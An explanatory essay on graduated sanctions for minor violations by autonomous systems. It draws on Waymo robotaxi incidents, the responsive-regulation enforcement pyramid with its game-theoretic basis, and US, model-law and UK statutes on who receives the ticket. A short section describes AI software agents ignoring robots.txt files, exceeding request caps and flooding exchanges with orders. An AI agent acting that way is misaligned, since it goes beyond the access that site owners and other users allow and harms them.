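# Graduated sanctions for minor rule violations by autonomous systems

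## Why is it hard to punish a minor violation when no human committed it?

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and grow more severe if violations continue or are serious. A driver pays a fine for speeding at first, but eventually loses their licence if they keep doing it. Autonomous systems now break small rules too. A driverless taxi makes an illegal turn or parks where it shouldn't, and a program that browses the web requests pages faster than a site allows. These are infractions, minor breaches that authorities normally punish with a warning or a small fine rather than treat as crimes. The usual penalties assume that a person broke the rule and could decide not to do it again. That assumption fails when the violator is software, and it isn't obvious what should replace it.

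### The San Bruno stop

Shortly after midnight on Saturday, 27 September 2025, a driverless taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco. The taxi was run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It turned from a left-turn-only lane, next to a sign forbidding U-turns. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and a fellow officer, who were looking for drunk drivers, switched on their flashing lights. The car pulled over, and the second officer looked inside and found no one.

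In Levenson and Rosenhall's account, the fullest of that night, the officers reported the turn to a Waymo representative through the car's two-way communication system, which the company had trained them to use. The representative thanked them, and the officers drove off, leaving the taxi where it was.

*Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'* (Sweeney, 2025) reports that two officers saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn, a first for both. The police department posted the story on Facebook, explaining that "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" and adding that it hoped reprogramming would prevent more illegal moves. Newsday (2025) counted more than 500 comments on the post, many from people angry that the police had not ticketed the company.

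Waymo first said that it was looking into the situation and that its driving system "is designed to respect the rules of the road". After reviewing the stop, it told Levenson and Rosenhall that it had taken "immediate steps to address this". The statement they quote does not describe those steps, so readers cannot tell from it whether the next Waymo at that junction would make the same turn.

The officers had no penalty to impose, but their call may have done more good than a ticket would have, because it went to the one company that could change how the car drives. Still, the company would face no consequence for doing nothing, and San Bruno had no way to find out whether it had acted.

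### What a ticket does to a human driver

Traffic law separates moving violations from parking violations, which explains why the officers could not issue a ticket. A moving violation is something a driver does with the car in motion, such as speeding, running a red light or making an illegal U-turn. In California in 2025, police could cite only a human driver or operator for one. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* defends the rule as sensible in ordinary cases, since it penalizes the person who drove rather than an owner who lent out the car. For a parking violation, the officer leaves the ticket on the vehicle and the registered owner gets the bill, whoever the driver was. Waymo therefore received 589 parking tickets in 2024, while California police had no way to cite it for an illegal turn.

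An ordinary traffic ticket is already a graduated sanction, and every stage of it falls on the human driver. Under the California Vehicle Code, the standard maximum fine for an infraction is $100, rising to $200 for a second within a year and $250 for a third, before court surcharges. A conviction for a moving violation usually also adds points to the driver's record, where insurers can see them and raise the premium. A driver who collects enough points within a set period can lose their licence temporarily.

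Penalties for minor traffic violations depend on the driver's licence. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), said in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the older rules addressed driving behaviour through citations "applied to that individual's driver license". Without an individual driver, there is no record to add points to and no licence to put at risk.

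States have addressed this in different ways. Arizona and Texas changed their laws so that police can cite a driverless car or give it a warning, as they can with any driver. In California, officers have been able since July 2026 to report an alleged violation to the DMV on a form called a notice of noncompliance. A citation like Arizona's would solve the San Bruno officers' immediate problem by giving them a name to write on the ticket, but there would still be no driver whom the citation could prompt to drive more carefully.

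### Who stands behind the car

When a taxi driver makes an illegal turn, the same person receives the ticket and can decide not to do it again. With a driverless taxi, those roles fall to several parties, who may not all work for the same company.

The developer controls how the vehicle behaves at a junction because it builds and updates the automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving without a human at the wheel. California's rules call this company the "manufacturer", even where another firm built the car. Groveman said notices go to the developer because "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

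The fleet operator runs the vehicles day to day and controls how many go out, in which districts and at what hours. A fleet here means all the vehicles under one operator, usually with the same software.

Parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner, who holds the title and registration and controls whether the car is available for service.

Remote staff in an operations centre take calls from police and help cars that are stuck. They influence one car for a short time. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car in California in the third quarter of 2026, over 33.3 million miles of driving, or about one stop every 206 miles. On these numbers, the cars do nearly all of their driving without such help, which makes it hard to treat a remote worker as the missing driver and ticket that person.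 In the accounts of the San Bruno stop, a Waymo employee appears only after the turn, on a call with the officers.

Waymo fills most of these roles itself. It develops the software and runs most of the service, and the cars under federal investigation for passing stopped school buses are "company-owned", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The roles are already more divided in Austin and Atlanta, where passengers get their Waymo through Uber. Bloomberg estimates that those fleets have more than 300 and more than 200 cars, respectively, as reported in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

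The more firms share the work, the easier it is to penalise the wrong one. Suppose one company owns the cars, a second runs them and a third writes the software. If the owner is fined for an illegal U-turn, it cannot change the code itself. It could complain to the developer or buy its next cars elsewhere, but both are slow ways to fix a problem at one junction.

### How software differs from a human offender

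**Cars with the same software share the same faults.** If one of them mishandles a situation, the rest probably will too. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, so when one person misreads a sign, an officer learns very little about the next driver.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three taxis drove into an active construction zone. Nobody was hurt. Waymo responded with a recall, the formal correction of a safety defect under US federal law, and the recall appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

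If each of the 11 incidents involved a different car, then 4,477 of the recalled cars had no closed-lane incident. A licensing authority that kept a separate record for each car, as it does for each human driver, would have found no such incidents for more than 99 percent of the fleet. Those clean records would have meant almost nothing, because the cars had just not yet come across a closed lane they would mishandle.

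**Penalizing one vehicle does not by itself change how that vehicle behaves.** *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo that a camera caught on 10 November 2026 driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still stuck to its windshield. Fines work on people partly because people remember them and would rather not pay another. A car has no such memory and no money of its own, and it will keep parking with the same software unless the developer changes it. Impounding the car would not help much either, because thousands of others running the same software would still be on the road.

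A company still pays the ticket, and companies respond to costs, but the fine has to be large enough for someone there to notice. A fine that would ruin a taxi driver's week can go unnoticed in the running costs of a fleet.

**A single update can correct every copy.** This gives regulators of software an advantage over traffic police, who must persuade drivers one at a time. The second recall that Waymo filed in November 2026 concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, when the cars already had the correction.

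When a developer doesn't know how to fix a fault, it can also use an update to stop the system from doing the activity in which the fault occurs. Waymo had no remedy for the closed-lane fault when it filed the recall, so it took its cars off freeways nationwide. The nearest human equivalent would be thousands of drivers giving up freeways on the same day because 11 of them had driven past cones into closed lanes.

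However, a software update helps only if it stops the violations. Late in 2025, Waymo sent out an update meant to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Freeway construction zones seem to present a similar problem. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

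Driving involves many rare combinations of signs, cones, buses and people waving, so a patch for the cases engineers have seen may miss the next variant. Fast updates can also do harm, since a badly tested one can put a new fault into every car at once. A regulator therefore has to check how the cars behave after an update, because its release doesn't prove that the behaviour has stopped.

### Software agents

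The same difficulty arises with software agents, which are AI programs that take actions on computer systems for a user or company, such as browsing, buying or trading. Their minor violations are harder to spot than an illegal U-turn.

Many websites publish a short file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, and many also cap the number of requests a visitor may send per minute. An agent comparing flight prices for a customer can ignore the file and exceed the cap within seconds. Similarly, a trading agent can flood a stock exchange with orders and cancel most of them moments later. Exchanges limit such traffic because every message uses capacity that other traders need.

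"Infraction" is a slightly loose term for these breaches, because a robots.txt file is a request from the site's owner, not a statute, and the limit on orders is often a rule that the exchange itself sets and enforces. But the breaches are small and easy to repeat, and no person decided on the particular request that broke the limit.

As with a fleet, a fault in one model can appear in many customers' agents, and blocking one account leaves the others running. The people involved are harder to identify, though. A driverless taxi has a number plate, and the San Bruno officers knew within about a minute whose car they had stopped, but a website's owner may see only a burst of traffic from an unfamiliar address. The customer also has more influence than a taxi passenger because the customer writes the instructions, and someone who tells an agent to get the data whatever it takes contributes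 to any violation that follows.

### The scale of the problem

Minor violations by driverless cars are worth a regulator's time because the cars drive so much, even though one illegal U-turn on an empty street at midnight hardly matters. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By Hubbard's figures, its cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week.

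The average American driver covers about 13,500 miles a year. At that rate, it would take about ten thousand people to drive the miles Waymo's cars covered in California in the third quarter. Each of those people would hold a licence and answer for a small share of the mistakes, whereas all of Waymo's cars run one developer's software. Even a very careful driver would commit many infractions over that distance, so a raw count of violations is a poor measure of how well the software drives. Crash statistics don't settle the matter either, because they omit violations that don't cause a crash, such as an illegal U-turn on an empty road.

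A regulator facing such a fleet can send the developer a notice, fine the operator, keep the cars out of a district, order a correction or withdraw a permit. The San Bruno officers had none of these options that night and could only make a phone call. Some of these responses will only cost somebody money, without reaching the people who can change the software. The regulator therefore has to work out which response, aimed at whom, will change the cars' behaviour.

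## How is an enforcement pyramid meant to work, and does it?

Regulators of mines, factories and nursing homes choose between informal warnings, fines and closure orders. Officials and scholars used to disagree about whether companies obey the law only when they fear punishment, or whether most will comply once somebody explains what is wrong. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that each side was right about some companies some of the time, and they proposed an order in which to use persuasion and punishment.

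The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite named their theory responsive regulation because enforcement responds to how the regulated party behaves. The regulator tries persuasion first, gets tougher if that fails, and relents when conduct improves. Many of the examples in their book come from the years Braithwaite spent watching inspectors deal with coal mines and nursing homes.

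### The levels of the pyramid

An enforcement pyramid is an ordered set of responses that a regulator picks from. Suppose an inspector finds a machine without a safety guard. At the base of the pyramid, the inspector explains the danger and asks the manager to fix it by a certain date. If the guard is still missing by then, the agency sends a warning letter. A civil fine comes next, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or a suspended licence. At the top, the company loses its licence for good.

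Ayres and Braithwaite offered these six levels as an example, but they cared more about the pyramid's shape. A bank regulator, for instance, would need different levels. The area of each level represents its share of enforcement activity, so persuasion forms the broad base and revocation the small tip. The regulator moves up when the company refuses to cooperate, whether the original violation was large or small.

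The most obvious reason to keep most cases at the base of the pyramid is that it saves inspectors time. Talking to a manager takes an hour, while a prosecution can keep an inspector from inspecting for weeks. Punishment can also backfire on people who meant well. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite that the nurses from a rival agency "always assume the worst", and found their visits demoralizing. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw a safety director or head nurse take the inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

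Some companies will take advantage of a regulator who only uses persuasion. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. These figures are an administrator's impression and shouldn't be relied on heavily, but they explain why the pyramid needs punishment at the top. Firms in the 75 percent comply partly because they don't want to be the only ones paying to comply.

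An enforcement pyramid needs a severe sanction at the top and usable ones below it. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and viewers would accept that only after an extraordinary offence, and the station knows this, so the threat does little to deter it. If the regulator also had a few milder sanctions, the station would have to expect a slightly harsher penalty for ignoring a warning, and a harsher one still if it continued to disobey.

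Ayres and Braithwaite called agencies that hold enormous powers but hardly ever use them "benign big guns". A study of 96 Australian regulators had found a cluster of these, including a central bank that could take over other banks and oil and gas regulators that could halt production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that they could not tell from the data whether these agencies secured better compliance. A regulator that never uses its strongest powers may have frightened everyone into complying, or may simply be too timid to use them, and a count of prosecutions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

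They scorned the opposite arrangement, in which inspectors constantly hand out petty fines with no serious penalty to back them up. They called these "flea-bite" fines and thought the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had lost the cooperation of businesses this way without deterring anyone.

Stepping down matters as much as stepping up. A company that has been fined and then repairs its conduct should find the regulator cooperative again, because otherwise it gains nothing by reforming. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) explains that the fixed order also limits the damage a penalty does to people's willingness to obey, because they accept a harsh measure more readily when they can see that officials tried talking first.

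### The game behind it

Braithwaite reached this strategy by watching people, but the political scientist John Scholz had already reached much the same one through mathematics, assuming that companies care only about money. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate.

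Scholz built the example from two air pollution cases in California. In one, the company and the agency cooperated on a change to the production process, which removed about 100 tons of emissions a year at a cost of perhaps $2 million. In the other, they fought in court, and the company spent more than $3 million a year to remove at most 75 tons. Scholz then imagined the two outcomes in which only one side cooperates. A company that deceived a trusting agency might spend only $1 million and remove 50 tons. If the company cooperated but the agency also insisted on the legally required equipment, the company might spend $4 million and remove 125 tons.

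From the company's side, the four outcomes have standard names:

- T, the temptation payoff: the company breaks the rule while the regulator trusts it.
- R, the reward: the company complies and the regulator is flexible.
- P, the punishment: the company breaks the rule and the regulator enforces strictly.
- S, the sucker's payoff: the company complies and the regulator enforces strictly anyway.

The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the two sides meet only once, the company should break the rule, since T is greater than R and P is greater than S.

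Repetition changes this, provided the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the other side did in the previous one. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, made the strategy famous through computer tournaments, in which it did consistently well against programs that game theorists had submitted. A regulator using it is flexible at first, gets strict in the round after a violation, and becomes flexible again once the company complies.

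Whether that is enough depends on how much the company cares about later rounds. Scholz measured this with a discount factor, w, between 0 and 1, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It reflects both the preference for money now over money later and the company's estimate of the chance of a next round. If the company thinks this is the last round, w is 0.

Against a tit-for-tat regulator, the company has three plans worth comparing. If it always complies, it earns R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − w). If it always breaks the rule, it earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). It can also alternate, breaking the rule in one round and complying in the next while the regulator is being strict, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

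Tit-for-tat sustains compliance when w is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). The first condition makes complying at least as good as always breaking the rule, and the second makes it at least as good as alternating between breaking the rule and complying. Axelrod proved that if neither of those plans beats compliance, no other plan does.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the first fraction is 1/2 and the second is 2/3, so the company needs a discount factor of at least 2/3. The table gives the total value of each plan.

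| Discount factor | Always comply | Always break the rule | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.9 |

At 0.5 the company does best by alternating. It breaks the rule, accepts one bad round, is forgiven and breaks the rule again. A regulator that forgives and forgets quickly is vulnerable to this, which is one reason to prefer a pyramid to a simple switch between mild and strict. A regulator that remembers the last offence and starts one level higher the next time can make alternating unprofitable.

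Scholz thought most companies would have a discount factor above the threshold, which was only 0.5 in the pollution example. Scholz estimated that an industrial company paying around 20 percent a year for its capital had a discount factor of about 0.8. Companies close to bankruptcy were the likely exceptions, because they couldn't wait for the reward.

A regulator can lower the threshold without raising penalties. In another of Scholz's examples, it fell from 0.67 to 0.23 when the regulator let cooperative companies reach the same goal by cheaper methods, which cut their costs by 10 percent. Reducing the sanctions for cooperative companies had about the same effect. Raising the penalty by the same amount for every company had no effect, because a company decides by comparing outcomes and the gaps between them had not changed. A regulator who treats careful and careless companies exactly alike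 therefore gives up most of the advantage of this strategy, however large the fines.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that having several levels of sanctions discourages delay. When a regulator has only one response, a company can save money by dragging out negotiations, even if compliance is cheap. If each month of delay brings the next sanction closer, stalling no longer saves the company money.

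### What bystanders learn from a mild penalty

Scholz's game has two players, but in practice other people usually watch. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal without much help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed graduated sanctions among the features that the long-lasting communities shared.

Ostrom's examples include Japanese villages that shared mountain land and sent out guards to catch anyone harvesting out of turn. A guard could settle a small offence on the spot for some cash and saké. More serious offenders lost their harvest and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back, and the amount depended partly on how quickly they made amends. As a last resort, the village could banish an offender.

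A mild first penalty in such a place lets the offender know that somebody noticed. That is often enough, since a farmer who takes water out of turn in a drought may be desperate and not a habitual cheat. The penalty also reassures the neighbours that the rule still holds and that they aren't fools for following it. Ostrom's reasoning here is close to Bowles's remark about the 75 percent.

The comparison with a government regulator is loose, because the villagers knew each other, used the same land and could see most of what went on. But with driverless cars it is easy to neglect the second job of a sanction, which is to reassure other people that the rules are enforced. The San Bruno officers' call reached Waymo but did nothing to reassure the people who complained on Facebook. Similarly, a private notice may lead a developer to fix the software but leave human drivers in town thinking that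 robots are exempt.

Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when a regulator fined one plant, other plants in the same jurisdiction responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. The fine worked mainly by making the regulator credible. If developers of driverless cars respond the same way, a regulator should care a good deal about whether rivals hear of a sanction.

How bystanders react to an escalation probably depends on what they think of the rule. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that the strategy is most likely to work where the law matches people's own sense of right and wrong, because regulators otherwise have little to appeal to when they try to persuade. Gezelius drew this hypothesis from theory and from ethnographic studies of compliance. It suggests a problem for minor traffic rules, since plenty of human drivers don't think it is wrong to stop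 briefly in a loading zone and may not approve of a regulator who escalates sanctions over it.

### Does it work?

The enforcement pyramid is popular with regulators. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Braithwaite (2015) collected dozens of examples, including tax offices, food inspectors, and aviation and maritime safety authorities. They did not evaluate whether any of these succeeded, and they warn that it is hard to tell an agency that applies the theory from one that has merely endorsed it. The list is therefore weak evidence that agencies use the pyramid, or that it works.

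Some of the better evidence comes from American workplaces. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, reviewed two decades of deterrence research, including comparisons of US jurisdictions that enforce OSHA rules differently. Jurisdictions that punished rarely but heavily, and otherwise cooperated, reduced injuries more efficiently than those that stuck to strict deterrence. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but the comparison is between general styles of enforcement, so it doesn't show whether regulators moved through the levels in the prescribed order or whether the order made a difference.

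Another finding in the same article fits the theory less well. Safety improved at plants after OSHA inspected and penalized them, and the size of the penalty hardly mattered. Ayres and Braithwaite had dismissed OSHA's small fines as useless, so by their account safety should have improved little. Scholz's explanation is that busy managers overlook risks they would want to fix if they knew about them. An inspection with a penalty brings one of those risks to their attention, almost regardless of the size of the fine.

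If that is right, the lower levels of the pyramid can work without much of a threat from above, at least against companies that made a mistake. The top may still be necessary. Scholz thought big penalties were essential for companies that refuse to cooperate, and that the largest credible threat determines an agency's bargaining power with everyone else.

John Braithwaite's website cites further support, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson, Melissa Rorie and Mariel Alper. Because the review pools many studies, it deserves more weight than any single agency's experience. But it covers corporate crime, where the offender usually has something to hide, so its conclusions about price-fixers or polluters are hard to apply to a company whose car made a bad turn.

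Overall, the case for combining persuasion with punishment looks fairly good, but the case for escalating through a particular set of steps one at a time looks much weaker. A regulator could reasonably combine persuasion and punishment without insisting on that sequence.

### Objections

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, tested the theory against the daily work of British regulators, using fifty interviews at the government department responsible for the environment, food and farming. They think the pyramid was a large advance on the old debate over whether to punish or persuade, but that it leaves out much of what makes enforcement difficult.

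A company often answers to several regulators at once, so it may not know whose warning to take seriously, and one agency may be escalating while another is seeking cooperation. Three bodies enforced the British rules on identifying cattle, and the police, local councils and a government department all dealt with illegal dumping. Operators of driverless cars already have this problem, since a fleet in California deals with local police, the DMV and the federal safety regulator.

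Braithwaite's later work treats the extra parties as a resource. On his website he describes a pyramid of "networked escalation", designed for poor countries, whose governments struggle to stand up to powerful corporations. A weak regulator brings in others to add pressure. This addresses the regulator's lack of power but does little to reduce confusion, because somebody still has to decide which agency leads and make sure the others know what it has already asked for.

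A more basic difficulty is that a regulator can't respond to violations it doesn't detect. Baldwin and Black describe fisheries inspectors who could check only a very small share of boats and landings, and auditors who concluded that nobody could determine how many violations went unseen. Scholz's game leaves this problem out, because each side learns after every round what the other did.

Suppose, using the earlier payoffs, that the regulator discovers only half of all violations and gets strict only after those. A company that always breaks the rule then earns 5 in half of the later rounds and 1 in the other half, for an average of 3. That equals the reward for complying, and the company also keeps the extra gain from the first round. So with these payoffs, a regulator that misses half or more of the violations can't make complying the better choice, however patient the company is.

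The best reply from Ayres and Braithwaite's side is that cooperation improves detection. Employees tip off inspectors they trust, as the safety directors in the mines did, and a company on good terms with its regulator has less reason to hide a problem. This helps where an insider knows about the violation and is willing to talk, but less with a fishing crew whose members all profit from the undeclared catch.

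Some companies don't respond to advice or threats, because they are incompetent or irrational. Climbing the pyramid one step at a time with them wastes time, and Baldwin and Black report the argument that regulators should work out what kind of company they are facing and start at the appropriate level. As a partial answer, *Responsive Regulation* had already proposed persuading badly run companies to accept outside help and shutting down the hopeless ones. Braithwaite later accepted that different kinds of company call for different strategies, although he still wanted the regulator to begin by negotiating.

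If a regulator's response depends on how cooperative a company is, one that argues about a trivial breach may face a harsher penalty than one that does serious harm and apologizes. Baldwin and Black attribute this fairness objection to the legal scholar Karen Yeung, and I don't think the theory has a complete answer to it.

Ayres and Braithwaite insisted that legislatures limit the maximum sanction for each offence and that companies keep a right of appeal to the courts. Such a limit would prevent the most excessive penalties. For instance, a city could decide that parking violations alone never justify taking away a fleet's permit. But a low limit also removes the threat that is supposed to make persuasion work, so legislators have to decide how much of that threat to give up to prevent excessive penalties.

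Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, is more suspicious of the theory's success. Gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out, yet the pyramid remained the best-remembered part of Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Mascini suggests that officials liked it because it justified their professional discretion, and that scholars liked it because it made business regulation look technical rather than political. Meanwhile, researchers neglected the book's larger questions about capitalism and democracy.

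Parker would reply that the pyramid is only one chapter of the book. The book also proposes tripartism, in which a public interest group gets the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to sue if the regulator does nothing. Tripartism is meant to guard against capture, in which officials come to put the company's interests first, because the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also make capture easier. This is a good defence of the book, but not of an agency that has copied the pyramid onto its website and left out the public interest groups.

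### How well the theory fits a developer

Much of the enforcement pyramid suits driverless cars rather well. Only a few companies develop them, those companies need permission to operate, and the same officials deal with them year after year. The study of 96 Australian agencies found that regulators were more likely to cooperate with companies when they dealt with a small number of them in a single industry. Regulatory capture is also most likely under these conditions, so a regulator of driverless cars has a greater need than most for outsiders who can see what it agreed to and object.

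The condition of foresight probably holds too. A developer that has spent years building a system in the hope of later profits should care a lot about whether it can still operate in five years. In Scholz's terms, it has a high discount factor. The exception is a developer that is running out of money or planning to leave the market. A regulator would be wise to watch for this, because the whole strategy depends on patience.

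The problem with the enforcement pyramid is that it assumes a violation is a choice. In Scholz's game, a company breaks the rule because it has compared the payoffs and decided that doing so is worthwhile. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at Waymo decided that the car should make the illegal turn in San Bruno.

A regulator who ignored this difference could make things worse. A large fleet will commit some infractions however hard its developer works. If the regulator treats each one as cheating and responds with strict enforcement, then after the first round a developer that is doing its best gets the sucker's payoff in every round (0 in the example), while one that isn't trying gets the punishment payoff (1). This gives developers an incentive to stop trying.

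Scholz's work on corporate mistakes suggests a better strategy, in which the regulator treats the infraction as information and judges the developer by what it does after learning of it. A developer cooperates if it investigates, tells the regulator what it found, keeps the cars away from the situation until it has a remedy, and checks that the remedy works. It defects if it ignores the notice, conceals similar incidents, or announces a correction it never tested. People at the company make these choices, so persuasion and threats can influence them.

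This also gives the mild levels of the pyramid a purpose that doesn't depend on fear. A notice can move a fault up a developer's list of things to fix, as an OSHA inspection did for a factory manager. Braithwaite heard a nursing home administrator say that staff would have no power over the owner without inspectors. A letter from the regulator might similarly help an engineer who has been asking for time to fix illegal turns.

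Harder cases arise when a developer cooperates and the violations continue, as they did when Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. Calling that cheating would be unfair, and another friendly conversation might achieve nothing. The regulator can instead use a sanction from the upper part of the pyramid without the accusation that usually goes with it. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted some sanctions to take away the ability to offend, for companies that can't be deterred. Suspending a licence is the usual example, but a regulator can restrict a driverless fleet much more narrowly, by keeping the cars off certain roads or limiting their hours until the developer shows that the fault is gone. Such an order protects other road users whether the developer was dishonest, careless or just unable to solve the problem.

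## Who receives the penalty when nobody is driving?

Before a regulator can demand a correction or collect a fine, the law has to specify who is responsible for the car. California sends its notices to the developer, while other jurisdictions have chosen the registered owner, the company running the cars, or a firm that volunteers for the role. The choice makes little difference to Waymo, which fills most of these roles itself, but it matters when separate firms own, run and program the cars.

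Some American states start by treating the software as the driver. FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 41. Motor Vehicles § 41-26-104. Licensing* makes the automated driving system "responsible for the compliant operation of the vehicle". This lets a car travel legally with nobody at the wheel, but the section does not name a person to receive the ticket. A state that wants to collect fines also needs a rule about who pays them.

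### Texas, Arizona and North Carolina

Texas law used to treat "the owner of the automated driving system" as the operator, in the older wording preserved in LegalFix's *Section 545.453. Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2019). That phrase could have meant the software company or a customer who had bought a car with the system installed.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced the state's earlier rules in 2025. The automated driving system is now the operator, but police issue "any citation for a violation of traffic or motor vehicle laws" to the vehicle's owner, or to the "authorization holder" if the vehicle runs under a state authorisation.

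A firm needs this authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The state has been able to enforce the requirement since 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. An applicant confirms in writing that its vehicles are insured, can obey traffic law and can come to a safe stop if the system fails. The department must approve any application that meets the requirements. It charges no fee, and the authorisation never expires.

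Tickets don't count against this authorisation, although it resembles a driving licence for a company. The department can suspend or restrict an authorisation on safety grounds only if a vehicle "is not in safe operational condition" and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, so an illegal U-turn on an empty street would not be enough. The Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a handout for police, explains that serious bodily injury means a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss of bodily function.

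Even in a serious case, the department cannot impose a restriction immediately. It first sends a notice and gives the company a reasonable period to correct the problem and certify what it changed. If the company does not, the department issues a decision, which the company has ten days to challenge. The restriction begins only when that decision becomes final. The company can then ask for a hearing, and if none takes place within 60 days, the restriction ends automatically.

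The department can act much faster over paperwork. It may suspend an authorisation immediately if the holder fails to update its documents within 30 days of a material change. In principle, officials could use this power against a company with many violations by asking it to reconfirm that its cars can obey traffic law. But the company could sign the statement again, so this would be a weak substitute for a rule about repeated infractions.

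The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* allows a car to run without a human driver only if somebody has submitted a plan for dealing with police and a written statement about the vehicle. The person who submits the statement acknowledges that they "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty". The section doesn't reserve this role for the developer or the fleet operator, so the companies can decide between themselves who submits the statement.

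Arizona's citations don't accumulate towards a suspension either. Under Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), the state can suspend a vehicle's registration for safety reasons only if the vehicle "is not in safe mechanical condition and endangers persons on the highway". That wording doesn't easily cover a mechanically sound car that makes illegal U-turns. Legislators probably also had software in mind, because the company's reply can describe adjustments to the automated driving system. Even so, each suspension applies to one vehicle, not to every car with the same software.

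North Carolina has the simplest rule. The General Assembly's *§ 20-401. Regulation of fully autonomous vehicles* makes "the person in whose name the fully autonomous vehicle is registered" responsible for a moving violation, and an officer can find that name in seconds. The section has no system for counting violations against anyone's permission to operate.

Parking tickets generally go to the registered owner in all three states, as they do for ordinary cars. Texas is more complicated because its citation rule applies only while the driving system is "engaged", and the legislature did not define when that ends. The system presumably still controls a car waiting at the kerb for a passenger, but not one parked overnight with the system off.

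### A company that volunteers to be the driver

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws for American states to adopt, tried to give every driverless car a legal driver able to influence how it drives. Its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) gives that role to a company, which it calls the "automated-driving provider". The provider must "take reasonable steps to comply" with the rules of the road and is also "responsible for a violation" when one occurs. In the commission's example, the provider receives the ticket when the car speeds.

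Companies choose whether to become providers, but an owner can register a driverless car only if a provider has agreed to take responsibility for it. A developer that wants to sell cars therefore has a strong reason to volunteer or find another company that will. To qualify, a company must have played a substantial part in developing a driving system, submitted a safety report on one to the federal regulator, or registered with that regulator as a manufacturer of vehicles or equipment.

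The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, objects in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* that these tests limit who can own and manage a fleet. The objection has some force for a taxi firm that knows how to run cars but not how to write code. However, such a firm could still own and run the cars if its software supplier acted as provider.

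The model law also comes closer than the Texas statute to giving companies a driving record. A state agency can investigate a provider at any time and withdraw its recognition, after which the provider's cars could lose their registrations. The commission suggests that states might build a system to "track and sanction" providers, like the one for human drivers. It leaves the details to the states, including how many violations are too many for a company whose cars drive millions of miles.

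### Britain's two responsible companies

Britain has the most detailed scheme, although it isn't operating yet. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility between two roles, which the same company may fill. The "authorised self-driving entity", which will often be the developer, has "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. For journeys with nobody ready to take the wheel, a "licensed no-user-in-charge operator", whose role is closer to a fleet operator's, is responsible for "the detection of, and response to, problems".

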